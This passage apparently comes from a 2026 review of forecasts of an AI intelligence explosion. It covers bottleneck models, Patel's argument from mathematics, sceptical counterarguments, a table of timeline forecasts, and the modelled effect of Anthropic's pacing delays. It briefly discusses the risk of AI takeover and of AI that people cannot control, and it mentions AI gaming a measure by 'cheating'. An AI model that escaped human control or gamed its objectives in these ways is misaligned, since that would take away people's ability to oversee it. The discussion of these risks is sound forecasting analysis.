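A shortage of chips could limit how much that labour adds to total research effort, but the evidence counts against the most severe bottlenecks. In the CES formula with ρ at −1, unlimited labour can at most double research output, yet a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress seems to require algorithms to improve about 2.5 times as fast. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is a 32-fold increase, far above anything measured so far. Davidson therefore still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find or use them without larger training runs.

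The last part is how much progress a given research effort produces. Davidson raises his estimate a little because some of the recent gains came because progress was easier than expected, for instance in reinforcement learning. He notes a trade-off between this part and the first. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to conclude that research became more productive for some other reason, which also makes an explosion somewhat more likely.

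He thinks it "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take three to five years, compared with perhaps one in an explosion. METR's assessment has shifted forecasts of when the takeoff will start much more than it has narrowed the range of forecasts for how long it will last.

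### Patel's argument from mathematics

Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

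Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 one won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By autumn 2026 an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord, who had studied the returns to swarms, objects that AI proves things well but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

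He then argues that their absence matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding and often value a proof for its ideas, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. A system that patiently tries thousands of combinations of known ideas, drawing on knowledge of every neighbouring field, could therefore be excellent at improving AI even though this is a poor way to do mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer of 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and one AI researcher told him that people could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

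This is a strong argument for AI getting good at AI research. The step from there to every other field is harder, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses objections to it. One critic, Cindy Wu, says most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure an AI can improve without cheating. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures of general ability. They can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. A better learning method also tends to help everywhere. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation and turned out to be good at generating images too.

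Another objection is that progress depends on data, which requires experts in each subject. Patel funded a study of datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better architectures did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which are the work of machine learning researchers. That answers the objection for reading and predicting text, but less well for management or surgery, where the useful data may not exist until somebody tries things and waits for the outcome.

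A commenter who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like this. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he expects an AI that is narrowly good at research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which would make its successors broadly capable. Those two models are about six years apart. If automation makes progress only two to three times as fast, as Davidson expects if there is no intelligence explosion, the same progress would take two to three years. Patel's date of 2030 could still hold in that case, even though the progress would take longer than the one year he expects.

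### Christiano's one chance in three

Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks a very fast one is quite likely. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if developers do not slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. By this he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers skip precautions that would slow them down.

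He argues in part that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have the abilities that matter outside one. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it would not need years of practice in every job before it became dangerous. If he is right, the gap between excelling at AI research and excelling at everything else could close quickly.

Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, but it is still growing at only about 3% a year. Superintelligence in 2027 would therefore arrive before AI had transformed the economy, contrary to what he expected in 2018. The takeoff could still pass his test if factories and institutions took several years to respond.

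### Naam's case against a runaway

The most developed sceptical argument of the autumn appeared six weeks before METR's assessment. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), Naam, who had also questioned the value of adding more agents, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. He doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. His argument goes as follows:

1. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks.
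2. Real research is harder than benchmarks, so high scores exaggerate how much AI can contribute.
3. Very large gains in AI's headline numbers bring sharply diminishing returns.
4. Progress so far shows no runaway acceleration.
5. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be necessary merely to maintain it.
6. Progress gets harder because the remaining ideas are harder to find.
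7. On the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

Yudkowsky's reactor is a rough model of a loop this weak. If the loop must be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, each unit of improvement leads to only another 0.1 to 0.2 units. A first improvement of 100 units then leads to another 10 to 20, which lead to one to four more, and the total never passes 125. AI would have helped, but most of the progress would still come from people, chips and money.

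Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He says he could easily be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He asks for better data.

METR's assessment weakens Naam's fourth step. A doubling of pace is the acceleration one would expect to see first if a runaway were coming, though it is not itself a runaway. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Naam's second step holds up better, because the assessment also relies on tasks with clear answers.

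Cotra shares his fifth step. Suppose research effort used to double every year, which kept software improving at a steady rate. For software to keep improving 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow 2.5 times as fast too, or about 5.7-fold a year. Chips and new staff still provide the old doubling, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of 2.8. If labour and experiments count equally, AI's boost to research labour must grow eightfold every year just to hold the new pace.

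Naam would presumably expect the acceleration to fade because of this, while Cotra expects AI's help to grow fast enough to prevent that. The reports from Anthropic's staff support her view, since the August forecast used an average speed-up of 4 and the informal figure by November was about 12. However, the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and both are self-reported. Another year of measurements like METR's would help a lot in settling the disagreement, if Anthropic published more of them.

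### Forecasts of different things

People who have mostly read the same evidence now give dates from 2027 to 2050. Some of them are forecasting different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can fully automate AI research (SAR) | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
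| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
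| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |

Patel calls his event superintelligence, though it is close to TED-AI and well short of ASI as either the AI Futures Project or DeepMind defines it. Mowshowitz also uses the word for SAR. He warns that people who discuss timelines may mean a system with certain abilities, its first large effect on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027, if it means SAR, is therefore compatible with a forecast of ASI by DeepMind's definition in the late 2030s.

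The panel's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) answered 2047. Both dates are conditional on the event happening this century. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before *TasteVal*, the METR assessment and most of the year's mathematical results, so the answers don't reflect the autumn's evidence.

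The panel's requirement that AI cover every occupation may also account for several years of the gap. If AI mastered 95 out of 100 occupations by 2030 and the last one in 2045, it could meet the TED-AI test, which requires 95% of remote jobs, in 2030, but the panel's event would not occur until 2045. Yet the panel sets a lower standard within each occupation, since beating the 90th percentile is easier than matching the best. Different definitions can hardly explain the whole two-decade gap.

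Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree even when forecasting the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Neither considers the difference huge. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. They disagree about how the world works, and tests during 2027 should show whose forecast was closer.

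### What a pause would change

All the early dates assume that nobody slows down on purpose. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced some first steps. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

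In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the pause, so researchers can keep finding better algorithms to use in the postponed run. The delay also happens only once, at a single company.

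A waiting period that applies to every new model has a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waits to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, in which a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delays add up over successive generations, and a delay to one generation makes the next start later.

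Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, six full waits would add only 84 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Even the 60-day version would add about four months. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement.
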